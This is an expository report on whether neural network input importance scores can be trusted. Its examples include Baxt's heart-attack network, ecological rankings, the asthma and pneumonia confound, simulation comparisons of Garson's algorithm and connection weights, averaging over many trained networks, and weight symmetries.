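The medical case began with a network described in *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making* (Baxt, 1990). The network was trained on half of 356 patients and tested on the other half. It correctly identified 92% of the patients who had had a heart attack and 96% of those who hadn't. Among patients whose electrocardiograms showed no evidence of an attack, it identified 80% of the heart attacks, which Baxt described as substantially better than the reported performance of physicians.

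Physicians wanted to know how the network did this. In 1992, Baxt published an analysis of the clinical variables that drove its decisions. Baxt (1994), in *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction*, then investigated why the effects of some variables clustered around two separate values. The effects depended on the patient's other data, so the same finding could affect the diagnosis quite differently in one group of patients than in another. An importance score that averages over patients hides this difference, just as averaging the slopes hid the effect of input 1 in the worked example.

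Some of the relationships that Baxt found also differed from what doctors had learned about the signs of a heart attack. Baxt suggested that the network might be accurate because it used relationships missing from accepted teaching. The network could equally have picked up peculiarities of the patients in the sample. Good predictions for new patients make it unlikely that the network learned only noise, but they don't show that each relationship is real, because a network can be wrong about a few minor variables and still get nearly all of its diagnoses right.

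Baxt and White (1995), in *Bootstrapping Confidence Intervals for Clinical Input Variable Effects in a Network*, used the bootstrap, a standard statistical method, to measure how much each variable's estimated effect depended on which patients were in the sample. The bootstrap makes a new data set by drawing cases at random from the original and putting each case back before drawing the next, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. Repeating the analysis on many such data sets gives a confidence interval for each variable's effect.

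An effect whose interval excludes zero is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. But all the new data sets come from the same patients, so if a hospital admits or records patients in an unusual way, every data set will have the same bias.

### Why agreement with experts is weak evidence

The ecologists treated agreement with experts as a reason to trust their networks, while Baxt treated disagreement as a possible discovery. The trout researchers did both. They took the curve for shelter as confirmation because field studies had already found that shelter mattered. The predicted number of trout stayed level above 1,300 metres, although the climate keeps getting harsher, and they concluded that the network had developed a more complex response to elevation than the simple gradient in earlier work. Comparing a ranking with expert opinion hardly tests it if agreement and disagreement can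 both count in its favour.

Some agreement was also likely from the start because of how the researchers chose their inputs. Ecologists already considered every input to the trout network important for trout, so there would be literature to support whichever one ranked first.

At Lake Pareloup, three of the eight inputs were reputed to be essential for young fish. A random ranking would put one of these three first 38% of the time, and at least one in the top two 64% of the time. It would put two of them in the top two places only 11% of the time, which is roughly the result Brosse and colleagues reported for four of the young fish. The agreement is therefore some evidence for the rankings, but it doesn't count as four separate successes because all four rankings came from the same 306 points in the lake.

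A more serious difficulty is that a ranking depends on the network as well as on the scoring method. If an odd sample of streams led a network to ignore shelter, an accurate scoring method would give shelter a low score, and ecologists would think the method was wrong. They might instead trust a poor method that gave shelter a high score by accident. Choosing a method because it agrees with experts therefore risks hiding the mistakes that Kingston and colleagues hoped to find.

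The experts' knowledge may not be independent of the network either. The trout researchers supported their curve for shelter with a 1995 thesis by Philippe Baran, which had also found that trout density rises until shelter reaches 2% and then levels off. Baran co-wrote the trout paper, and his thesis was about trout in the same mountains, so the two analyses may well share some data. If they do, the match shows that two statistical techniques found the same pattern in overlapping data.

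A comparison with experts would be more convincing if the experts first wrote down their own ranking, in enough detail that it could turn out to be wrong. It would also help to rank the same network's inputs with several methods, include a random ranking, and have the experts judge the results without knowing how each was produced.

### Comparisons that a ranking can fail

In *Null-model Validation of MLP Input Contribution Analysis in Ecology* (2006), Watts and Worner found a way to test a ranking without asking experts. Their data covered 459 regions of the world, with 135 climate variables for each region and records of whether each of four insect pests was present: the green peach aphid, the cabbage aphid, the greater grain weevil and the common fruit fly. Conventional statistical models had not worked on these data.

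The researchers set aside 20% of the regions. For each species they then drew 1,000 random divisions of the remaining regions into training and test sets, trained a network on each, and ranked the climate variables by their average score under the connection-weight method. To find out whether the ranking was any good, they trained new networks on only part of the list:

1. Rank the variables by the absolute size of their average scores.
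2. Take variables from the top until their scores add up to 10% of the total for all 135.
3. Train networks on these variables alone.
4. Train other networks on the same number of variables chosen at random.
5. Compare the two groups' accuracy, and repeat the procedure for 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%.

They measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the records and 0 for agreement no better than chance. This suits pest data because when a species is absent from most regions, a model that always predicts "absent" will usually be right but will have a kappa of 0.

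The networks with top-ranked variables did better in all 36 comparisons, nine for each species, and every difference was statistically significant. Watts and Worner also checked that the random selections overlapped with the top-ranked ones about as much as expected by chance. They concluded that the scoring method was generally sound and that the variables it identified could be considered significant with some confidence.

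A ranking that was no better than random would probably have failed this test, so the test is a real improvement on comparing the ranking with earlier literature. But the researchers measured accuracy on the data used to train the networks, because they wanted to know how the inputs affected learning, and this made the test easier to pass. Even if climate were unrelated to where these insects live, a few of the 135 variables would match the map of an insect's presence by chance, and the networks would tend to give those variables large weights. New networks trained on the same few variables would then fit the same regions better than networks trained on a random selection, and the useless ranking would pass. Comparing accuracy on the regions that the researchers had set aside would have ruled this out.

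The test also can't show whether the variables are in the right order. For the cabbage aphid, the first comparison used the top five variables as a group, so reversing their order would not have changed the result. The exact order may not have meant much anyway, because the scores were spread over many variables. Depending on the species, it took 31 to 35 variables to reach half of the total score. If neighbouring variables have nearly equal scores, a small change in the data can make them swap places.

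The physicists Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes wanted to forecast radon levels at the Canfranc Underground Laboratory in the Pyrenees, so that staff could schedule maintenance for weeks when the level was low. They tried networks with 10 to 60 past weeks as inputs and 10 to 100 hidden units. The best one used the previous 12 weeks and had 55 hidden units. Garson's algorithm and the connection-weight method both ranked the most recent week as the most important input.

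The researchers noticed that the network's forecasts looked like the real measurements shifted by one week, so they compared them with a rule that repeats last week's value. The network's typical error was 10.51, against 11.42 for the rule. The gap in average absolute error was smaller, at 8.28 against 8.40. Even this small advantage may be overstated, since they appear to have picked the best network by its error on the same weeks, and about a third of the networks they tried did no better than the rule.

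This comparison makes the top rank of the latest week believable, but it also shows that the other eleven weeks matter little. The two methods give different results for those weeks, and the paper describes the difference inconsistently. In the results section, Garson's algorithm gives relatively high importance to the first five weeks, while the connection weights drop off faster. In the conclusions, the first five weeks are still relevant according to the connection weights and much less important according to Garson's algorithm. Someone deciding how many weeks to keep would learn more from the errors of the networks the researchers tried than from the scores, which the researchers hoped would help people build better predictors.

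### Asthma and pneumonia

Even a correct ranking of the inputs to an accurate network can mislead someone who has to decide what to do. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another system, which learned readable rules from the same data, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

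In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it. Hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment more than offset the added risk. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned this pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

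An example with invented numbers shows why this is dangerous. Suppose 10% of all pneumonia patients die, while those who also have asthma die 5% of the time with intensive care and would die 20% of the time without it. A model that predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma is correct, and will stay correct for new patients as long as hospitals treat them the same way. But if a hospital sends these patients home because their predicted risk is low, 20% of them will die. To decide whether to send them home, the hospital needs to know their risk without intensive care, which the model doesn't predict.

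A rank for asthma would not have revealed any of this. If Garson's algorithm had put asthma third out of forty inputs, doctors would have seen nothing strange, because they already believed that asthma matters in pneumonia. They might even have taken the ranking as a sign that the network had learned some medicine. The connection-weight method could have done better, because a negative score would have suggested that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and that would probably have alarmed a doctor who saw it. But the score would have been the same whether asthma or intensive care protected the patients. Telling these apart requires knowing how the hospital treats its patients, and none of the ranking methods uses that information unless the analyst adds it.

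Caruana and colleagues built a model that is easier to inspect. It adds up a separate contribution from each variable and from some pairs of variables, so a doctor can see whether asthma raises or lowers the prediction. They found the same misleading pattern for asthma, and pointed out that an expert could correct that part of the model by hand. Removing asthma from a network's inputs might not work, because the network could learn the same pattern from other inputs that are more common in people with asthma.

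The curve for shelter in the Pyrenees has the same limit. The researchers only observed the rivers and didn't add shelter to test its effect, so adding logs could attract fewer trout than the curve predicts.

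## Experiments with known answers and with repeated training

Nobody knows how much shelter matters to Pyrenean trout, so a ranking made from trout data can't be checked against the right answer. Several groups of researchers therefore tested the ranking methods on data generated from a known formula, to see whether the methods picked out the inputs that matter in the formula. Others kept their real data and trained the same network repeatedly from different random starting weights, to see whether the ranking stayed the same.

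### Rankings of simulated data

Gevrey and colleagues had used data on real trout nests. Olden and colleagues instead used Monte Carlo simulation to generate many random data sets from relationships they had defined in advance, so they could compare each method's ranking with the true one.

The connection-weight rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true rankings, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other method. Only connection weights consistently put all the inputs in the right order, while the other methods at best identified the few most important inputs.

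This is much better evidence than agreement with what ecologists already believed, because a method could fail the test and most did. It isn't quite independent, since Olden had proposed the method that did best with Jackson two years earlier. The 0.92 is also an average over many simulations, so an ecologist with a single trained network may get a better or worse ranking.

An earlier simulation also supported using the weights. *Determining the saliency of input variables in neural network classifiers* (1997) compared a score based on connection weights with stepwise selection in a standard linear classification method, and found that the score identified the significant variables quite well. This is easier than ranking, because it only requires separating the inputs that matter from those that don't.

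In *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, Fischer (2015) argued that most of the systematic comparisons shared the same methodological shortcomings, and ran a new simulation to show how to avoid them. The simulation reversed the earlier result, with Garson's method doing better than connection weights in every sample.

Both results are possible, because either method can win if the data suit it. Consider a network with two inputs that range from −1 to 1:

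f(x) = 5 tanh(0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2) − 5 tanh(0.2x_1 − 0.1x_2)

The weights are small enough to keep both hidden units on the nearly straight part of their curves, so the two effects of input 1 almost cancel and the output is within about 5% of x_2. Moving input 2 across its whole range changes the output by about 2, while moving input 1 never changes it by more than 0.04. The connection weights are correct, at 0 for input 1 and 1 for input 2, but Garson's algorithm gives input 1 twice the importance of input 2, at 66.7% against 33.3%.

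The toy network from the first section, for fish that avoid both shallow and deep water, gives the opposite result. Its two hidden units have connection-weight products of 4 and −4, which add up to a score of 0 for depth, even though depth is the only input. If the network also had an input with a weak but steady effect, the connection-weight method would rank that input above depth. Garson's algorithm would give depth a large share because it ignores the signs of the weights.

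A simulation made up mostly of steadily rising or falling relationships would therefore tend to favour connection weights, and one made up mostly of humps and dips would tend to favour Garson's algorithm. How far Olden and colleagues' result extends depends on which relationships they put into their data. Different relationships in the data might also explain why Fischer got the opposite result, but so could equally differences in how the two studies trained their networks or defined the true ranking.

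Even when the formula is known, the ranking depends on how importance is defined. Suppose y = x_1 + x_2², where the inputs are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared term accounts for two thirds of the variance in y, so x_2 ranks first by share of variance. But the correlation between x_2 and y is 0, because large positive and large negative values of x_2 both raise y. A researcher who defined true importance by correlation would put x_1 first and mark down any method that put x_2 first. If the formula is a simple weighted sum of independent, standardised inputs, these definitions all produce the same order.

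As in the trout example, the result also depends on how well the network has learned the relationship, so an accurate scoring method can appear inaccurate because of the network's mistakes.

### Curved relationships and correlated inputs

Kemp and colleagues included harder cases when they tested their own method, which randomizes a trained network's inputs one at a time. They generated data with linear relationships, nonlinear relationships and correlated inputs, and trained networks on each. Their method ranked the inputs correctly for every data set, and did as well as or better than connection weights.

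Such a method works on both toy networks. Randomizing depth would ruin the fish network's predictions, whether depth raises or lowers the output. In the network with two inputs, randomizing input 1 would hardly change the output. The method doesn't use the weights, so its results don't depend on how the computation is divided among the hidden units.

Randomizing inputs can still mislead if two of them carry the same information, as two neighbouring barometers do, because the network may rely on only one. Kemp and colleagues' success with correlated data is encouraging, but they were also testing a method they had just proposed.

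*Comparison of recent methods for inference of variable influence in neural networks* (Papadokonstantakis, Lygeros and Jacobsson, 2006) tested four other methods on artificial and real data sets that differed in size, complexity and noise. One method used information theory, one analysed the network's weights, and one set the weights of each input to zero in turn. The fourth was automatic relevance determination, a Bayesian technique that gives each input's weights their own penalty and adjusts the penalties during training so that the weights of unhelpful inputs shrink towards zero.

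Setting weights to zero and analysing the weights generally led to different conclusions from automatic relevance determination, even with larger data sets, although the networks were about equally accurate. The information-theory method's results mostly matched those of the first two methods, but deteriorated more as the number of inputs grew.

If two methods disagree about the same network, at least one of them is wrong or they measure different things. But automatic relevance determination changes the training, so here the methods may have described different networks that reached similar predictions by using different inputs. More data would not necessarily remove that kind of disagreement.

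### A fault that the error measure hid

The time series that Kingston and colleagues generated allows a closer look, because they published the scores as well as the true coefficients. Each value in the series followed the rule

x_t = 0.3x_(t−1) − 0.6x_(t−4) − 0.5x_(t−9) + ε_t

where ε_t is random noise. These are the overall connection weights of the two networks from the first section, which had almost equal errors:

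| Steps back | True coefficient | 3 inputs, no hidden units | 15 inputs, 2 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| 9 | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| 12 | 0 | Not an input | 3.498 |
| 13 | 0 | Not an input | 3.530 |
| Each of the other ten | 0 | Not an input | Between −0.388 and 0.469 |

In the larger network, the three real inputs rank just below the two irrelevant ones, in the right order and with the right signs.

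Kingston and colleagues took this as support for examining the weights, because only the weights showed that something was wrong. The larger network had a slightly better error measure, and the two networks' outputs almost coincided when plotted.

Kingston and colleagues' randomization procedure then corrected the fault. The first round only reduced the hidden units from five to two, and later rounds removed the remaining hidden units and the twelve useless inputs. They ran it with backpropagation and again with the shuffled complex evolution algorithm, which searches from several random starting points at once and regularly mixes the results. Both versions kept exactly the three correct inputs, and every overall connection weight was within 0.1 of the true coefficient.

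But the weights of the larger network looked wrong only because the researchers knew the answer. A hydrologist working with monthly records of a real river who found the largest scores at 12 and 13 months would probably take them for a yearly cycle. The ranking would be false even though it agreed with what everyone knows about rivers. The repeated comparison with networks trained on shuffled data exposed the useless inputs without requiring any knowledge of the answer.

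The large scores for the values from 12 and 13 steps back may not even describe what the network did. A network that never received those two inputs gave almost the same outputs as the one that did, so the inputs can hardly have affected the larger network's predictions on these data.

A hidden unit with a very large input weight and a very small output weight could cause this. If a tanh unit has an input weight of 70 and an output weight of 0.05, the connection weight is 3.5. But tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the unit can't change the prediction by more than 0.1. Such a small jump could fit a little of the noise and slightly reduce the error, as in the larger network. Kingston and colleagues give only the overall scores, not the separate weights, so this explanation is a guess.

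The artificial data also allowed a better test than the weights or the usual error. Kingston and colleagues generated a second series without the noise and compared the final networks with it. The three-input network trained with shuffled complex evolution had an error of 0.100 against the noise-free series and 0.544 against the noisy one. The square of the first error is about 3% of the square of the second, so nearly all of the usual error came from noise that no model could have predicted. It is therefore unsurprising that the usual error failed to separate a good network from a bad one. Kingston and colleagues don't give the noise-free error of the fifteen-input network, which would show how much harm its extra inputs did.

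In the successful recovery, the true process was linear and the final networks had no hidden units, which made them closely related to ordinary regression. The experiment shows that the procedure can remove unneeded hidden units, but not that the scores are right when hidden units are needed.

### Training networks that are easier to interpret

Kingston and colleagues simplified a network after training it, while Orna Intrator and Nathan Intrator also changed the training to try to get more dependable interpretations. Their 2002 paper, *Interpreting neural-network results*, addresses the problem that training can reach many different solutions, so the relationships an analyst finds in one network may not reappear in the next. They generated data from known models, used techniques meant to make the interpretation more robust, and drew graphs showing the effect of each input and the interactions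 between inputs.

They also compared forms of regularization, which are restrictions that discourage a network from fitting noise. A common form is weight decay, which adds to the error a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights. The hidden unit described above, with weights of 70 and 0.05, would incur a large penalty because its squared weights add up to about 4,900. Two weights of 1.87 have the same product, but their squares add up to only 7. Weight decay would therefore make such a misleading score much less likely.

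Intrator and Intrator concluded that networks must also include skip-layer connections, which run directly from the inputs to the output. The formula then becomes

f(x) = b + Σ_i a_i x_i + Σ_j v_j g(w_j·x + c_j)

where a_i is the direct weight of input i. One likely advantage is that the direct weights can represent any straight-line trend, leaving the hidden units to represent only curves and interactions. Without direct connections, the hidden units have to reproduce the trends as well, and they can do so with many different sets of weights.

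Garson's algorithm, if applied to the hidden layer alone, misses the direct weights of the skip-layer connections and gives no importance to an input whose whole effect is linear. The partial-derivative method can still be used by adding the direct weight a_i to the formula for the slope of the output.

The earlier conference version, *Robust Interpretation of Neural Network models* (1997), concluded that the method worked well but warned that people may sometimes misinterpret the networks, especially those that are less robust approximations of the true model. The later paper makes the stronger claim that networks with "sufficient regularization" can be interpreted reliably. With simulated data, a researcher can increase the regularization until the known model appears. But the later paper also applies the method to deaths within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis, where there is no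 known model for comparison.

Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa tested sixteen methods of selecting inputs from a trained network on seven classification problems, with and without weight decay, which other researchers had recommended before using such methods. Weight decay made some methods less effective but seemed to improve the worst ones. It may therefore mainly help scores that large, useless weights can easily distort.

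Maier, Kingston and Lambert (2006) pointed out that methods of extracting knowledge from a network's weights generally ignore the uncertainty about whether training has found the best set. An analyst can roughly estimate this uncertainty by training the network again.

### Fifty networks for one bus survey

De Oña and Garrido did this on a large scale with their survey of bus passengers in Granada. In 858 completed questionnaires, passengers rated twelve aspects of the service from 0 to 10, along with its overall quality, which the networks were trained to predict. De Oña and Garrido trained fifty networks for each size of hidden layer from one unit to thirty, 1,500 in all. Networks with six hidden units had the lowest average error on the test data.

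They examined the fifty networks of that size, which differed only in their random starting weights. Most of the 1,500 networks had average percentage errors below 5%, so these had trained successfully. A researcher who trained only one network could easily have ended up with any of the fifty, and would have had little reason to train another.

The importance scores varied widely from network to network, though two inputs varied less under some methods. With the profile method, bus frequency always scored above 70% and cleanliness always below 50%. With the perturbation method, frequency always scored above 55% and cleanliness always below 20%. But with connection weights, and especially with partial derivatives, any input could score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the starting weights.

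Brosse and colleagues had found little variation among the ten networks they trained for each fish population, so instability is worse in some problems than in others. The twelve ratings in a passenger survey probably overlap a good deal, because passengers who like the service tend to rate several aspects highly. This overlap lets a network reach the same prediction in many ways.

De Oña and Garrido proposed averaging each input's scores over the fifty networks and ranking the averages. The four methods then produced similar orders:

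| Aspect of the service | Profile | Perturbation | Connection weights | Partial derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Information | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Proximity | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Punctuality | 5 | 4–5 | 6 | 4 |
| Safety | 6 | 4–5 | 5 | 8 |
| Courtesy | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Temperature | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Fare | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Space | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
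| Accessibility | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Cleanliness | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The rank correlations between these columns range from about 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means identical orders. This is a large improvement for methods that seemed almost arbitrary when applied to a single network.

The sizes of the scores still differ between methods. With the most important input set to 100%, cleanliness scores 3% with the profile method, 7% with perturbation, 27% with connection weights and 44% with partial derivatives. A bus company would draw different conclusions from 3% and 44%. De Oña and Garrido suggest asking an expert which method's percentages are closest to what they would expect, but this has the same weakness as the trout studies, where researchers used prior opinion to decide which results to believe.

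They also support the averaged ranking by comparing it with earlier research on bus services. They say that all four methods classify frequency, speed, punctuality and proximity as the most important inputs, in agreement with studies that used other techniques. This doesn't quite match their own results. The list omits information, which all four methods ranked third, and includes proximity, which perturbation ranked seventh.

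### What averaging can remove

Averaging scores across networks works for the same reason as averaging repeated measurements. If the starting weights raise an input's score in some networks and lower it in others, these chance effects tend to cancel. The typical error of an average of fifty independent scores is 1/√50, or about 1/7, of the error of a single score.

Averaging over fifty networks still leaves some uncertainty. If an input's scores were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, their standard deviation would be about 29 points, and the average of fifty would have a standard error of about 4 points. The average scores from partial derivatives were 49% for temperature, 48% for safety, 45% for fare, 44% for cleanliness and 43% for space, so another fifty networks could easily rank these five inputs differently. The order of the top three is more certain because all four methods produced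 it, although they all used the same fifty networks.

Training more networks doesn't help with errors that they all share. They all learned from the same survey, so a peculiarity of the passengers surveyed at the bus stops in 2007 could affect them all in the same way. An analyst can estimate part of this uncertainty with the bootstrap, as Baxt and White did for patients with suspected heart attacks. To account for uncertainty from both the survey and the training, the analyst has to vary the passengers in the sample as well as the starting weights.

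Averaging doesn't correct a fault in the scoring method either. For example, if every network accurately learns a symmetrical hump, the connection weight will be close to 0 in each network, and so will the average. The four methods in the bus study calculate importance in different ways, so their agreement makes a fault in any one of them less likely to explain the top ranks. But the methods could agree and still be wrong, and nobody could check the ranks because the true importance of the twelve ratings was unknown.

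### What an averaged ranking describes

An averaged ranking need not match the ranking of any of the networks behind it. It can, however, describe a committee, which is a model that predicts by averaging the outputs of all the networks. Suppose the fifty networks have outputs f_1(x) to f_50(x). The committee's prediction and its slope for input i are

F(x) = (1/50) Σ_m f_m(x)  and  ∂F/∂x_i = (1/50) Σ_m ∂f_m/∂x_i

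The committee's slope is the average of the networks' slopes, so when an analyst uses average signed slopes as scores, averaging the networks' scores gives exactly the committee's scores.

The same is true of connection weights if the networks have linear outputs. Fifty networks with six hidden units each can be joined into one network with 300 hidden units, with every output weight divided by fifty. Its connection-weight scores are the averages of the original networks' scores. De Oña and Garrido used logistic outputs, so the match is exact only for a committee that averages the signals before applying the logistic function.

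With perturbation scores, the average across networks can differ from the committee's score, because the method squares the changes in output. Suppose a disturbance to an input raises one network's output by 1 and lowers another's by 1. Each network has a score of 1, so the average is also 1. But the output of the committee of the two doesn't change, so its score is 0. The average correctly reflects both networks' sensitivity to the input, but not the committee's.

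De Oña and Garrido averaged the networks' scores rather than their predictions, to get a stable ranking. They credit Cao and Qiao (2008) with the earlier idea of applying sensitivity analysis to a committee of networks that perform well. Someone who averages the scores but predicts with only one of the networks has a ranking for a different model from the one in use.

The two barometers from the first section show how large the difference can be. Imagine fifty networks that predict rain from two equally good barometers and a humidity reading. Half of them rely on the first barometer and half on the second:

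| Input | Score in 25 networks | Score in the other 25 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First barometer | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Second barometer | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Humidity | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The averaged ranking puts humidity first, even though a barometer comes first and humidity second in each of the fifty networks. Air pressure is the most important information in every network, but averaging splits its score between the two barometers. Adding the two barometer scores together before ranking would give the right result, but the analyst would have to know beforehand that both inputs measure the same thing.

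It is less obvious which inputs belong together in the bus survey. Speed, frequency and punctuality could all partly reflect how long passengers think a journey takes. De Oña and Garrido recognise that they can't identify a unique set of most important variables because the ratings are correlated, and averaging doesn't change that.

Whether to average out the variation between networks depends on what the ranking is for. It makes sense for a transport researcher who wants to learn about passengers, not about the effects of the starting weights. But someone checking one particular network before using it needs to know how it differs from the others. If that network responds strongly to cleanliness and the other forty-nine don't, averaging will hide the behaviour that the check should find.

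Researchers should publish the spread of the scores with the average. De Oña and Garrido did this with plots for each method, and they describe an approach by Paliwal and Kumar (2011) that trains a network repeatedly and uses the first and third quartiles of its weights to judge importance. For the barometers, even a count of how often each input came first would show that humidity never did. For the bus service, the profile method's spread supports the conclusion that all fifty networks responded strongly to the rating for frequency.

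## Why weights alone do not settle a variable's importance

De Oña and Garrido's fifty networks had different weights and somewhat different predictions. Critics of the weight-based scores point out that two networks can have different weights and still make exactly the same predictions. If a score differs between two such networks, it can't be measuring how much an input affects the output.

In an online forum for users of SAS, a statistics package, rboire proposed measuring each variable's importance by adding up the absolute sizes of its input weights and dividing by the total for all variables. Wendy Czika, a SAS employee, replied that the company doesn't generally advise this, since completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. She linked to Warren Sarle's page on importance. In his FAQ, Sarle refers readers to the same page and to a bibliography, with the warning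 "don't believe everything you read in those papers".

Whether the objection succeeds depends on the score, because some changes to the weights leave a score as it was.

### Ways to change the weights and keep the predictions

The simplest change is to reorder the hidden units. If two units swap places along with their weights and biases, the network adds the same terms in a different order.

An analyst can also reverse the signs of a tanh unit's input weights, bias and output weight without changing its contribution v_j tanh(w_j·x + c_j), because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). The same change works for logistic units if the analyst also adds the old value of v_j to the output bias. Ten hidden units can be arranged in 10! orders with 2^10 choices of sign, so about 3.7 billion sets of weights give the same predictions. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a set of research notes, reports a suggestion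 from two 1990s papers that these copies of the best weights help explain why training from different starting points produces networks that behave almost the same.

Many newer networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and output 0 otherwise. Multiplying the sum by a positive number therefore multiplies the output by the same number. An analyst can multiply a unit's input weights and bias by any positive number and divide its output weight by the same number without changing the predictions, so infinitely many sets of weights are equivalent.

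A network can also contain redundant units. If we add two identical hidden units and give them output weights of 5 and −5, their contributions to the output cancel, whatever their input weights are.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that tanh networks allow no other changes. His theorem, in *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map*, covers networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and a linear output. Such a network is minimal if no network of the same kind with fewer hidden units computes the same function. If two minimal networks give the same output for every possible input, then reordering hidden units and flipping signs turns one into the other. A network is minimal exactly when it meets three conditions:

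1. No output weight is 0.
2. No hidden unit has all its input weights equal to 0.
3. No two hidden units receive sums that are always equal, or always equal except for their sign.

For these networks, "completely different sets of weights" is too strong, because the sets differ only in the positions and signs of the same numbers. Linear hidden units allow much more freedom, since an analyst can mix them with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the output weights. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* raises the possibility that nonlinear networks have a similar freedom, and argues that this would be a good reason not to interpret single units as standing for particular features of the data. Sussmann's theorem rules out such freedom for minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer.

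### Which scores change

Reordering the hidden units doesn't change any of the scores, because they all add up contributions from those units. Flipping the signs of a hidden unit's input and output weights doesn't change them either. Garson's algorithm ignores signs, and the connection-weight method multiplies an input weight by an output weight, so the two reversals cancel.

Rescaling a ReLU affects one version of Garson's algorithm. Suppose the worked example from the earlier sections had ReLUs instead of tanh units:

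f(x) = relu(2x_1 + x_2 + x_3) − relu(2x_1 − x_3)

If we divide the input weights of the second unit by 10 and multiply its output weight by 10, every prediction stays the same. But the version of Garson's algorithm that multiplies each unit's shares by the size of its output weight now gives the three inputs importances of 65.2%, 2.3% and 32.6%, instead of 58.3%, 12.5% and 29.2%. In a network whose hidden units rely on different inputs, such a change can reverse the ranking of the inputs. The version in which the output weight cancels gives the same results as before. So do the version that adds up path products and the connection weights method, because each product w_ji v_j is unchanged.

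The sum of absolute input weights that rboire proposed fails this test badly, because rescaling a single unit can make it dominate the total. *Feature Selection Based on Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints* (2020) adjusts its own weight-based score so that such rescaling has no effect.

Cancelling pairs affect every version of Garson's algorithm. Let us add two tanh units to the original example, each connected only to input 2 with a weight of 8, and give them output weights of 5 and −5. The predictions don't change at all, but the scores do:

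| Score | Inputs 1, 2 and 3 before | Inputs 1, 2 and 3 after |
|---|---|---|
| Garson, output weight cancels | 58.3%, 12.5%, 29.2% | 29.2%, 56.3%, 14.6% |
| Garson, shares times output weight | 58.3%, 12.5%, 29.2% | 9.7%, 85.4%, 4.9% |
| Garson, path products | 57.1%, 14.3%, 28.6% | 4.6%, 93.1%, 2.3% |
| Connection weights | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

If the pair had instead used a fourth input that has no effect on the output, Garson's algorithm would have ranked that input first. So the critics are right that the algorithm's score isn't a property of the function the network computes. Training is unlikely to produce a pair that cancels exactly, but a network with more hidden units than it needs may contain units that nearly cancel.

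The critics' argument doesn't work against connection weights in networks with one hidden layer. For tanh networks with a linear output, this follows from Sussmann's theorem. An analyst can reduce any such network to a minimal one by deleting units that contribute only a constant and merging units that receive the same sum. These steps don't change the connection-weight scores, so two networks that compute the same function have the same scores. The argument also doesn't work against partial derivatives, profiles and perturbation scores, because they depend only on the network's outputs or their slopes.

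### What connection weights measure in a ReLU network

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a linear output, we can identify exactly which part of the function determines the connection-weight score. The following derivation is original to this report, but it is short enough to check by hand.

1. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when its sum is positive and 0 when its sum is negative. The output's slope for input i is therefore the sum of w_ji v_j over the units that are active, meaning those whose sums are positive.
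2. Choose a direction d for which w_j·d isn't 0 for any hidden unit that has a nonzero input weight. Almost every direction qualifies.
3. Start anywhere and move far enough along d. The term w_j·d eventually outweighs the bias and the starting point, so the active units are those with w_j·d above 0. Far enough the opposite way, the active units are those with w_j·d below 0.
4. Each unit is thus active at exactly one of the two ends. Adding the slopes at the two ends counts every product w_ji v_j once, which gives C_i, the connection-weight score. (A unit whose input weights are all 0 adds nothing to either side.)

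An input's connection weight is therefore the sum of the output's slopes for that input far out in two opposite directions. In the ReLU version of the worked example, raising input 3 far enough leaves only the first hidden unit active, and the slopes for the three inputs are 2, 1 and 1. Lowering input 3 far enough leaves only the second unit active, and the slopes are −2, 0 and 1. The sums are 0, 1 and 2, which are the connection weights.

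So the function does fix the score, but through its behaviour far from the data, where nobody has checked the predictions. Suppose depth is a standardised variable that stays between −3 and 3 in every sample. Three networks could model its effect as follows:

| Network | Prediction for x between −10 and 10 | Connection weight |
|---|---|---|
| relu(x + 10) − 10 | x | 1 |
| relu(x + 10) − 10 − relu(x − 10) | x | 0 |
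| relu(x + 10) − 10 − 3 relu(x − 10) | x | −2 |

All three networks predict the same numbers for every real lake, but according to the connection weights, depth raises the prediction in one, has no effect in another and lowers it in the third. More samples from the same lakes would not distinguish the networks, because no sample makes the unit relu(x − 10) active. The training error therefore doesn't depend on that unit's weights. A unit that is inactive for all the training cases keeps its existing weights unless weight decay shrinks them. The connection-weight method still counts those weights in full.

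Two tanh networks that compute different functions can't agree exactly over a whole range of inputs, but their predictions can be close enough that the difference doesn't matter in practice. Adding the term 2 tanh(x + 12) − 2 raises the connection weight by 2 but changes the prediction by less than 0.0000001 for x between −3 and 3. Sussmann's theorem assumes that the analyst knows the function exactly, which is impossible from a finite set of noisy measurements. This may partly explain why connection weights varied so much among the fifty networks trained on the bus survey.

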